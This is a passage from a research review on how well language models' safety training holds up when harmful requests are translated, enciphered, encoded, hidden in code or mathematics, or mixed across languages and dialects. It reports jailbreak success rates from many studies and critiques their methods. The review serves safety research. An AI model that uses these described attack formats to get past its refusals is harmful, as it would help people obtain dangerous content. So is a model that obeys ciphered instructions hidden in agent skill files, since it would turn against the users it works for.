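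That is weaker evidence of equal safety than it sounds. To avoid bad translations, Marx and Dunaiski translated each request back into English and kept only the 47 that came back unusually close to the original. With so few prompts, a measured rate of 17.4% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 31%. The filter also probably favours short, plainly worded requests, which may be the easiest to refuse. All seven models had their lowest harmful compliance rate in English, so there may well be a modest gap that the study was too small to detect. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2 Flash, were also far from the newest when the paper appeared in May 2026. Still, none of the measured rates was close to the 53% that GPT-4 reached in Zulu three years earlier.

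A second experiment used 55 conversations that each spread a harmful request over several messages. Depending on the model, the rate of harmful compliance ranged from 52.7% to 83.6% in English and from 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili. Rates were lower in Xhosa and Zulu, and the models produced more gibberish in those languages. The models were therefore at least as vulnerable to these multi-message requests in English as in the other languages.

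Marx and Dunaiski then had people take over the conversations, with native speakers correcting the translations and adapting to the model's replies. The average harmful compliance rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%, and they conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. But the human testers also raised the rate in English, which needed no translation, by 15.3 points, compared with only 12.3 for Xhosa and 12.7 for Zulu. Much of the increase probably came from people being better than a fixed script at keeping a conversation going.

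*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found a related effect in two older small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. When long role-play stories disguised the harmful requests, translating them into Bengali raised the refusal rate by 28 points in Llama and 41 in Qwen. The replies that weren't refusals were also less harmful than in English. The paper attributes this to the models following an elaborate story less competently in other languages. Its limit on reply length also cut off more of the non-English answers, which take more tokens, and this may account for part of the drop in harmfulness. Direct requests mostly showed the opposite pattern, with more harmful answers outside English.

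Translation can weaken both a model's safety training and the attack. A study that mixes direct requests with disguised ones will average these two opposite effects, and could report almost no gap even when both are large.

### Large gaps in African languages

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. The order roughly follows how much text exists in each language.

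The experiment's design limits how much these numbers can support. It used one model and only 14 requests per language, so each request moves the result by about seven percentage points. The English requests were blunt, while Faruna wrote the others with local framings such as folklore, historical research or a role-played ruler, so the comparison changes both the language and the framing. The scoring program looked for refusals using English phrases like "I cannot", so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. The paper's formula for its summary measure, one minus the ratio of the two refusal rates, gives 0.61 for Igala, but the paper reports 0.55, which is the simple difference between the rates.

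*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) has stronger evidence of a large gap because it includes harmless requests. On average across several model families, models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in mid-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The models often still answered harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so a general failure to follow instructions can't explain the whole drop. One of the models, Qwen2.5 7B, is small and dates from 2024, and larger or newer models may do better.

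*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers some much newer models and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Twi and Wolof. Its scenarios are set in particular African countries. Each has two harmful and two harmless requests, and native speakers checked the translations. The English versions keep the same local setting, so only the language changes, unlike in the *LSR* comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the models' answers from 0 to 100.

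| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 24.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

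The safety scores rate how well a model handled both harmful and harmless requests, so Qwen3.5 4B's score of 36 doesn't mean it answered 64% of the harmful ones. A garbled reply also scores badly. Azime and colleagues often found what they call incidental non-assistance, in which a model gives no help only because its reply is incomplete or unintelligible.

The models that wrote worst in the African languages also had the lowest safety scores there, which suggests that limited command of the language causes much of the gap. A version of Qwen3.5 4B adapted to African languages supports this. It scored 50.6 for safety in those languages, against 36.0 for the ordinary version, though it did worse in English (70.0 against 78.0). GPT-5.6 Luna's lead may be slightly inflated because the judge belongs to the same model family. That bias should affect Luna's 2.1-point gap less, because the gap compares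 the judge's grades for the same model in two conditions.

Size and age don't fully explain how safely a model responds across languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave ten models a tool and examined their replies to harmful requests when they didn't call it. Across seven languages, only 2.0% of these replies were harmful. Qwen3.5 27B produced no harmful replies, but the rate for Gemma 4 31B, a recent model of similar size, ranged from 1.7% in its best language to 24.5% in Igbo.

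### Tests by governments and developers

Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere ran a joint test in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The institutes newly translated more than 6,000 prompts, and people read the answers in each language.

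Both models usually did slightly worse outside English, but stayed within about 10–15% of their English results. The lag appeared in Mandarin and Japanese as well as Swahili, which suggests the problem isn't limited to low-resource languages. In five of the languages, including Mandarin and Swahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions. Part of the lag may reflect language skill, because an answer had to be relevant as well as safe to count as acceptable, and gibberish was more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Vij and colleagues used a single run per language and few human readers, and they treat their figures as indicative.

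Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview found minimal differences in its responses to harmful requests across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. This is reassuring for speakers of those languages, but none of them is low-resource, and GPT-4 already refused over 90% of harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and Mandarin in 2023. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in low-resource languages and mixed-language prompts.

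In *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2 ...* (January 2026), Ma, Wang and colleagues tested several leading models in 18 languages. They asked the models to judge whether other people's prompts and answers were safe, so the results don't directly show how the models themselves respond to translated requests. They scored the verdicts with F1, which rises as a model catches more unsafe items and raises fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 1. On prompts from a standard set, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 in every language, and Gemini 3 Pro between 0.83 and 0.90, with English highest.

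Scores varied far more on a second set based on the AI rules of different countries. GPT-5.2 scored 0.91 on the Arabic prompts and 0.74 on the Japanese ones, while Doubao 1.8 scored 0.45 in Chinese and 0.20 in Hindi. But the rules differ between countries, so this set doesn't isolate the effect of translation. The steady scores on the standard set show that leading models can recognise ordinary harmful content about equally well in 17 fairly well-resourced languages, but not that they act on that recognition when they receive the request themselves.

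### Is safety training tied to English?

The strongest form of this claim is that English features trigger refusal. If so, every model should be safest in English and become less safe in languages further from its safety data. Grok's results contradict that, as do GPT-5.6 Luna's nearly equal results in ten African languages. A weaker form is that models learn refusal mostly in English and carry it over imperfectly to other languages. The carryover would depend on the model's command of each language and on the developer's training data, so gaps should vary from family to family, as they do. The effect varies even for translations into well-resourced languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), translating part of a prompt into Spanish had an estimated effect on refusal of between 0.5 and 13.7 points across four models.

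But the weaker form doesn't predict a reversal either. The habit tied to English may be helpfulness. If a developer trains a model hard to comply with requests, mostly in English, its willingness might carry over imperfectly to Bengali, making it more cautious there. Zhang and colleagues suggest something close to this when they mention different targets for helpfulness and safety, but they don't explain the mechanism. If this is right, Grok should also be less helpful with harmless requests in Bengali, but MultiJail has no matched harmless requests to test this.

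Models can also refuse more often in a language other than English. *PowerBench* cites a finding that Chinese developers' models are more likely to refuse questions about China's politics in Chinese than in English. On *PowerBench*'s own requests, which cover other topics, 22 models refused about as often in Chinese as they did on average across eight languages. The extra refusals seem to depend on the combination of topic and language, and most likely come from what the developers trained the models to refuse.

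A reversed gap is not a sign of deep safety training, because if Grok's refusals depended only on what a request means, it would refuse at about the same rate in English and Bengali. Grok is also not reliably safer outside English. Under one of the attacks that Ma and colleagues tried, Grok 4.1 Fast gave safe responses 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese.

Equal rates like GPT-5.6 Luna's are better evidence of deep values, provided that the model's safety data left out languages such as Twi and Wolof, which only OpenAI can know.

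## Experiments with ciphers, encodings and code

Ciphers and encodings are the sharpest test because they remove every familiar word from a request but leave its content exactly recoverable. Translation is a weaker test because a Spanish version keeps many words that resemble the English ones, and a bad translation can change what the request asks for. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) defines the standard a model would have to meet: a safe response to one version of a request should guarantee a safe response to every version with the same meaning.

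Encoding is an imperfect test because hardly anyone sends a chatbot innocent questions in Base64, so the encoding alone may make a message look suspicious. The decoding instructions that usually come with the message can also change a model's behaviour.

### Base64 in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful prompts and sorted the replies by hand. The models are obsolete and the numbers are out of date, but the experiment is still worth studying because it varied the format of the request and the format of the reply separately.

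| Condition | GPT-4 answered | GPT-4 refused | Claude v1.3 answered | Claude v1.3 refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3% | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Request and reply in Base64 | 34% | 66% | 38% | 56% |
| Only the request in Base64 | 9% | 88% | 0% | 97% |
| Only the reply in Base64 | 6% | 94% | 3% | 94% |
| Encoded request with no instructions | 16% | 81% | 3% | 94% |

The remaining replies were unclear. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 answered three prompts, compared with one in plain text, and Claude answered none. A difference of two prompts could easily be luck. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered eleven and Claude twelve. Most of the effect therefore came from using Base64 for both, so the 34% doesn't measure the effect of changing the input format alone, although the first two rows look like a plain case of mismatched generalization and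 people usually cite them as one.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the encoded request matters more than the encoded reply. For GPT-4 this conclusion rests on three prompts against two, and for Claude the order is reversed. The last row supports the conclusion a little better, since GPT-4 answered five requests sent in Base64 with no instructions. Wei and colleagues attribute the strength of the combination to the influence of what a model has already written on whether it goes on to refuse. So this experiment mixes the effect of an unfamiliar request with the kind of shallowness that Qi and colleagues later found in the opening of an answer.

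GPT-4 also refused 21 of the 32 requests in the condition where it did worst. Either its safety training applied to Base64 prompts fairly often, or it tended to refuse Base64 prompts regardless of their content. Wei and colleagues sent only one harmless prompt in each format, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't read Base64, answered 3% of these requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and gave unclear replies to 62% of those requests. Five of its twelve clear replies were harmful.

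### CipherChat and CodeAttack

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) built CipherChat, a test in which a model converses in cipher. The prompt explained the cipher and gave three sample exchanges, which in the main version showed harmful answers. On requests about crime, written as the ASCII numbers that computers use for letters, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 68.3% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 37.2%.

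Much of the effect depended on the harmful samples. With those samples, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 1.0% of requests in plain English. In ASCII, the rate was 6.5% without any samples and 2.0% with harmless ones. Neither the encoding nor the harmful samples had much effect alone, as in the Base64 experiment. Two other ciphers give better evidence of a failure caused by format. With harmless samples, GPT-4 still gave unsafe replies to 39.7% of requests in Morse code and 25.6% in a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a few places along the alphabet.

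Yuan and colleagues also tested a prompt that talked about communicating in a cipher but gave the harmful samples and the request in ordinary English. GPT-4's rate of unsafe responses was 70.9%, higher than in ASCII. An experimenter who tested only the real ciphers would have attributed the whole effect to the change of format.

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) places a harmful request inside an unfinished computer program that the model has to complete. The experimenters stored the request first as a whole sentence, then in two forms that were progressively less like one. Average harmful compliance across eight models rose from 51% to 68% to 78%. The experimenters concluded that safety training generalises worse the further the input is from ordinary language.

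The average conceals a split between the models:

| Model | Most like a sentence | Intermediate | Least like a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| Claude 1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| CodeLlama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |

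Only the first three models complied with more harmful requests at each step away from ordinary language. The others complied less with the last form than with the one before it, and Ren and colleagues found that the smaller models often misread the last form, taking the first word of the request for the whole task. So moving further from ordinary language increased harmful compliance only while the model could still understand the program.

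The choice of programming language also mattered. On a smaller set of 50 requests, moving from Python to Go, which is rarer in training data, raised Claude 2's compliance rate from 24% to 74%. This resembles the gap between English and low-resource languages. But code also introduces a competing objective, finishing the program, which these models had practiced a great deal. Ren and colleagues suspect this too, and found that adding unrelated, harmless code to the prompt raised Claude 2's rate from 36% to 54%. CodeLlama 70B, which is Llama 2 70B with further training on code, complied with 93% of requests in the most sentence-like form, compared with 40% for Llama 2 70B. The extra training may have strengthened its tendency to complete code, or it may have weakened the effects of its safety training.

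### Why an abler model can be more vulnerable

Yuan and colleagues drew the lesson that more powerful models are less safe in cipher. Their own figures suggest something narrower. A model can give a harmful answer only if it can read the request, so the harmful compliance rate is roughly a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{reads}) \times P(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{reads})$$

People checked 50 replies per format and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant. Dividing the share of unsafe replies by the share of valid ones gives a rough estimate of the second factor.

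| Format | Model | Valid replies | Unsafe replies | Unsafe as a share of valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII, English | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 37.2% | 78% |
| ASCII, English | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.3% | 68% |
| UTF, Chinese | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 39.2% | 75% |
| UTF, Chinese | GPT-4 | 98% | 46.2% | 47% |
| Unicode, Chinese | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 26.6% | 37% |
| Unicode, Chinese | GPT-4 | 98% | 10.7% | 11% |

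By this estimate, GPT-4 was less likely than GPT-3.5 in all three formats to answer a harmful request that it could read. It answered a higher share of all harmful requests in ASCII because it could read many more of them.

If more capable models can read more encoded requests but answer a smaller share of the harmful ones they read, harmful compliance should first rise and then fall. Suppose three models can read 10%, 90% and 100% of encoded requests, and answer 80%, 60% and 10% of the harmful ones they can read. Their harmful compliance rates are 8%, 54% and 10%. The weakest and strongest models have similar rates, but the weakest can't read most of the requests, while the strongest recognises that they are harmful.

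A real model can be at different stages for different formats. In CipherChat, Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of ASCII requests and none were unsafe, so it had apparently reached the last stage for that encoding in 2023. The same model complied with 84% of requests in the hardest form of CodeAttack. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, found a similar contrast within GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It decoded all 50 of their Base64 requests and answered 10% harmfully. With a word-level cipher of their own, it decoded 98% and answered 40% harmfully. They suspect that developers had added the well-known encodings to their safety data. If so, the 40% is better evidence of how deep the model's values are, although a new cipher also has to come with instructions, which could affect the result.

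*Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on requests encrypted under more and more layers of cipher. The model recovered fewer of the requests with each added layer, but harmful compliance rose before it fell. With reasoning switched on, compliance peaked at a higher number of layers and reached a higher rate, over 65%. Reasoning improved the model's ability to read harder formats more than it improved its caution in them.

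A separate filter can lag even further behind, as Wei and colleagues warned. In *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), the filters Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard blocked none of 100 harmful prompts in Base64 or Morse code. In ROT13, Llama Guard 3 blocked two and WildGuard blocked none.

### Recognising the request after decoding it

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes a transcript that illustrates the last stage. A user asked in ROT13 how to pay for a website without the police tracing the payment, and told the model to reply in plain text without printing the decoded message. In its written reasoning, o1 decoded the message letter by letter, noted that the user wanted to avoid the police, compared this with OpenAI's policy and concluded that the encoding was a trick, and it then declined. GPT-4 mostly couldn't read ROT13 the year before.

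It is one example, which the developer chose and shortened. The user also asked for a plain-text reply, and models in the Base64 experiment already refused most requests when asked to reply in plain text.

Such a refusal may also not be evidence of deep values because, once o1 had decoded the message, the request was in plain English in its own reasoning. A model that relied on English trigger words might refuse at that point too. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) supports the idea that a model can decide this late. When the experimenters fixed the text of a model's reasoning, its choice between refusing and complying varied much less, so the model had not decided before it began to reason. A reasoning model may therefore be safe in any format it can convert to English while its English refusals remain shallow. To test for this, an experimenter would also have to vary the wording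 of the decoded request.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, tested for recognition of harmful content more directly by asking models only to decode a text, not to act on it. With a Caesar cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of harmless texts exactly but only 64% of harmful instructions. GPT-4o's rate fell from 90% to 76%. A second score gives credit for partly correct wording. On the harmful instructions, Claude scored 0.65 out of 1, almost the same as its exact-match rate, so its outputs were nearly always either perfect decodings or nothing close, which is the pattern refusals would produce. GPT-4o scored 0.95, so most of its misses were small errors. Claude seems to have recognised harmful content inside the cipher and refused to decode it, which Maskey and colleagues count as over-refusal.

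### Results from 2026

Some small open models still can't read common ciphers or encodings. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the models tested could decode ROT13, and Llama 3.1 8B couldn't read Base64 either. Two larger models, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, gave harmful replies to about 21% and 18% of 150 Base64 prompts. All of these models date from 2024.

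A high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model has reached the last stage. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) swapped letters for look-alike characters and sent four small models both harmful and harmless requests on matching themes. The models could read this format well. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones, compared with 92% and 10% in plain text. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could still tell many of the harmful requests from the harmless ones. Llama would have looked slightly safer in a test with only harmful requests.

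The same experimenters then sent plain text inside the prompt that normally announces the encoding. Llama refused 83% of these harmless requests, so most of its blanket refusal was a reaction to the announcement. Qwen refused 12%, about the same as without the announcement, so the look-alike characters themselves caused its extra refusals.

The clearest comparison of newer commercial models uses requests encoded as mathematics. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) first added mathematical notation to requests while leaving their wording visible, which on average hardly changed harmful compliance. They then had a helper model rewrite each request as an abstract problem in three branches of mathematics and physics. The table gives results for 159 requests.

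| Model | Plain request | Rewritten as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 22.0% | 21.4–44.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.6% | 50.3–60.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.9% | 14.5–31.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5% | 13.2–32.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 50.9–57.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.4% | 49.7–65.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 58.5–67.3% |

OpenAI's models fit the predicted fall, since both GPT-5 models did much better than GPT-4o mini, but Google's don't, since Gemini 3 Flash did no better than its predecessor. Vicuna, an old model that is poor at mathematics, may have been protected partly because it didn't understand the requests. So a more capable model doesn't automatically recognize such requests, and whether it does probably depends on how the developer trained it. Even GPT-5 was far from immune, with rates of 25–52% on a second list of 100 requests.

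These numbers should be read with caution. GPT-5 had a separate filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model, which may explain part of its lead. A single model judge labelled the answers, with no human check. An abstract problem also isn't a pure format shift, because a model may not be able to fully recover the original request from it. The model could then fail to refuse because it couldn't tell what the problem was about.

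Chen, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, tested still newer models and measured separately whether they decoded instructions and whether they carried them out. The ciphered instructions were hidden in files that an AI agent loads while doing a job for someone else, so obeying one is a different failure from answering a user's harmful request. Of the Caesar-cipher instructions that each model fully decoded, Claude Haiku 5.5 carried out 2.6%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 33.3%, GPT-6 Sol 44.4% and Gemma 4 31B 59.5%. Haiku and Sonnet decoded similar shares, 55% and 60%, so decoding ability can't explain the difference between them.

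## Experiments with mixed languages, dialect and style

Many people mix languages, use a dialect, misspell words or write informally when they use chatbots, while few write in cipher. Pretraining data contains all of these common variations, so a failure on them is harder to attribute to unfamiliar input. But a change in style can also change the meaning of a request or suggest a different kind of user, in which case a different answer may be reasonable.

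### Mixed languages

Code-switching is normal among bilingual people. Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, tested an extreme version of it. For each of the 315 MultiJail requests, they had GPT-4o blend versions in ten languages into one message. The average message contained nearly eight languages and was about one-fifth English. They tested ten models in May and June 2024, so the results are dated. The table gives harmful compliance for six of the models, and the share of harmless questions in each format that the models understood.

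| Model | Harmful compliance, English | Harmful compliance, Javanese | Harmful compliance, mixed | Harmless questions understood, English | Harmless questions understood, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 21.0% | 26.0% | 98.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4% | 19.0% | 29.5% | 96.4% | 78.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 99.0% | 81.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3% | 28.6% | 33.6% | 98.2% | 79.0% |
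| Qwen1.5 7B | 20.5% | 41.1% | 46.7% | 95.9% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1% | 37.2% | 43.2% | 94.6% | 77.6% |

Average harmful compliance across these models rose from 14% in English to 30% in the mixed version. Much of the rise may come from the low-resource languages in the mix. For the last three models, translating the requests into Javanese alone produced 70–80% of that increase. Claude 3 Sonnet's rate stayed low, but most of the MultiJail requests came from data Anthropic had published, and Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude was trained on them.

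The models understood fewer harmless questions in the mixed format, which by itself should have lowered harmful compliance. Yoo and colleagues got better evidence from a second version of the test, which started from machine translations instead of human ones. In this version, GPT-4o understood 87% of the mixed harmful requests, nearly as many as in English (89%), but gave harmful answers to 23.5% of them, compared with 13.7% in English. So incomprehension probably doesn't explain GPT-4o's failures, although GPT-4o also wrote the mixed requests and graded the replies, including its own.

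Yoo and colleagues found that mixing just two languages raised harmful compliance above the rate for a single language, and that adding more languages raised it further. The effect therefore appears without mixing eight languages in a sentence, which hardly anyone does.

In *SpeechJBB*, Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026) tested input closer to ordinary use. They translated 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics between English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, mixed two languages in each message, and turned the text into synthetic speech. Native speakers checked both the wording and the audio. The table gives average results for the harmful requests across nine models that accept spoken input.

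| Reply to a harmful request | One language | English and another language | Two languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 81.5% | 79.3% | 69.8% |
| Off-topic reply | 2.0% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Harmful answer | 16.4% | 17.0% | 20.9% |

Mixing in English, probably the most common habit among bilingual chatbot users, raised harmful compliance by only 0.6 points on average. Pairs such as French and German had a larger effect, but more than half of the drop in refusals came from off-topic replies rather than harmful answers. Models also differed widely. GPT-4o's harmful compliance rose from 6.8% with one language to 16.8% with a pair that excluded English, while that of SALMoNN, an older open model, fell from 24.8% to 10.7%.

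The models also answered fewer harmless requests in these pairs, 55.7% compared with 70.9% in a single language. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that if comprehension were the only problem, harmful compliance would have fallen too, so its rise must reflect a failure of safety training. This argument rules out the possibility that the models understood nothing, but they may still have understood the requests only partly.

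Refusals of harmless requests rose slightly, from about 25% to 28%. Missing trigger words should have made them fall, so the rise fits better with weaker recognition of harm. However, this is only weak evidence, because the figures are averages over nine very different models.

### Transliteration and repeated translation

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compared translation, code-switching, transliteration and repeated translation in 18 languages. It started with 385 harmful requests and gave each a harmless twin by replacing only the harmful words. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, all small open models from 2024.

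Their scoring makes the results hard to interpret. They discarded replies that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, and counted every other reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. A fluent but irrelevant reply therefore counted the same as a harmful one.

The possibility that the models misread the requests matters most for transliteration. Llama failed to refuse 99% of the harmful requests in Korean written in Latin letters and 97% of those in romanised Chinese. But the romanised Chinese had no tone marks, so many different words looked identical and a reader would have had to guess which was meant.

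Ifebi and colleagues conclude that script matters more than the amount of training text, because transliteration had almost no effect on languages that already use Latin letters. But some of those figures look wrong. Qwen failed to refuse 90% of requests in ordinary Scottish Gaelic and 0% after transliteration, which should have barely changed the text because Scottish Gaelic already uses Latin letters. A processing error seems a more likely cause than the script.

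The code-switching test translated only the words that distinguished a harmful request from its harmless counterpart and left the rest in English. Llama failed to refuse 85% of these requests when those words were in Zulu and 82% when they were in Yoruba. But if a model can't understand the Zulu words, it is left with an English sentence missing its harmful part, which gives it little basis for refusing.

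The fourth shift translates a request from English into another language, back into English, and then into the other language again. Compared with a single translation, this raised Aya's rate in Korean from 14% to 51% and Llama's in Hindi from 15% to 48%. But the method deliberately lets the meaning drift, so the final request may be milder or vaguer than the original.

#### What happened inside the models

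Ifebi and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations alone. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, the probes ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 85% of the time, even though the models often answered the harmful requests. Late-layer probes did little better than chance in Yoruba and Zulu.

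They then computed a *refusal direction*, a direction in the activations along which refused and answered requests differ, from the English prompts:

$$\hat r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{refused}}-\bar h_{\text{answered}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{refused}}-\bar h_{\text{answered}}\rVert}$$

Each $\bar h$ is an average activation, and dividing by the length leaves only the direction. In their account, a model refuses when the projection of a request's activation $h$ onto this direction, $\hat r \cdot h$, exceeds a threshold. They conclude that for languages like Hindi the model represents the harm, but the signal is too poorly aligned with the refusal direction to reach the threshold. In the least-resourced languages, the model hardly represents the harm.

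This result would be important because it would mean that these models detect harm but fail to act on it. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each harmful request differs from its harmless twin by only a few words, so a probe could succeed by detecting words about violence, even if the model doesn't represent the meaning of the whole request. Ifebi and colleagues also found that the directions separating harmful from harmless requests in the least-resourced languages were nearly perpendicular to the English ones, but badly estimated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

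Their explanation also implies that languages with a stronger harm signal should have a stronger refusal signal. That was true of Qwen (a correlation of 0.53), but the relationship was reversed in Llama (−0.68) and Aya (−0.79).

They suggest that code-switching works differently, by disrupting how a model identifies the language, but they didn't test this. They describe their whole account of what happens inside the model as correlational. An experiment that changed the activations and checked whether refusals returned would be much more convincing.

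### Dialect and judgements about people

In the 1960s, Wallace Lambert and his colleagues at McGill University asked people to rate recorded speakers on traits such as intelligence and dependability. The listeners didn't know that some of the voices belonged to one person speaking two languages, so any difference in how they rated that person had to come from the language.

In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models, using African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained on human feedback.

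This experiment involves no harmful requests, so it tests fairness rather than refusal. People who rate a model's answers can easily spot an insulting statement about Black people and mark it down. They are much less likely to notice that its answers are slightly less favourable to people who write in African American English, because the difference shows up only when they compare many answers. Their feedback could therefore teach a model what not to say about race while barely changing how it judges people. The model's fairness would then be shallow in the same sense as a refusal that depends on English words, because it would depend on whether the text names a race.

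The two versions of a text in such a test are not fully equivalent, because a reader can learn something about the writer from the dialect. But dialect is not evidence about a writer's intelligence or honesty, so a fair judge would ignore it when assessing those traits.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, but developers still use feedback training, which is one likely source of the problem. Haq and Saldías cite a 2025 study by Mire and colleagues, which found that the reward models that score answers during this training often gave lower scores to text in African American English. Feedback training may therefore sometimes reinforce the bias.

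#### Dialect compared with a stated identity

Haq and Saldías tested Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B on 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, asking for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Other prompts stated no identity but gave the instruction in African American English, Singapore English or standard English. Haq and Saldías report that dialect reduced refusals to near zero and call this a "dialect jailbreak".

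The details don't support that name. Qwen never refused, so the result comes from Gemma alone. A keyword search flagged 1,743 of Gemma's replies as refusals, but the keywords included phrases such as "provide the full prompt", and only 38 of the replies were outright refusals. The other 1,705 were evasions such as asking for the rest of the text, which is a natural response to half a sentence.

| How the prompt signalled identity | Evasive replies from Gemma |
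|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 630 |
| User says he is white or Singaporean (two conditions together) | 848 |
| African American English | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
| Singapore English | 16 |

African American English produced slightly more evasions than standard English, so the dialect did not bypass the model's safeguards in this comparison. The model evaded more often when users stated an identity, and most often when they said they were Black. This difference in how the model treated people is worrying, but it has little to do with dialect.

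Haq and Saldías checked 504 replies by hand and found the keyword search accurate. However, they counted any failure to complete the sentence as a refusal, so the check can't show that safety training caused the refusals. The dialect prompts were synthetic, made by adding a few well-known dialect features to a one-line instruction. The prompts included no harmful requests, so the experiment can't show whether dialect weakens refusals of such requests.

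### Slang, spelling and technical vocabulary

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, tested harmful requests in dialect and several other styles. They wrote 440 requests on 44 topics as plain instructions and rephrased each in 20 ways. The table shows the harmful compliance rate for the plain instructions and the change in percentage points for five of the rephrasings. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

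| Model | Plain instruction | As a question | Slang | Uncommon dialects | Technical terms | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 | +12 | +14 | +19 | +5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | −1 | +3 | +6 | +15 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +2 | +5 | +3 | +10 | +8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | −1 | +9 | +10 | +10 | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −1 | −4 | −4 | +17 | +12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −8 | −4 | −1 | +13 | −2 |
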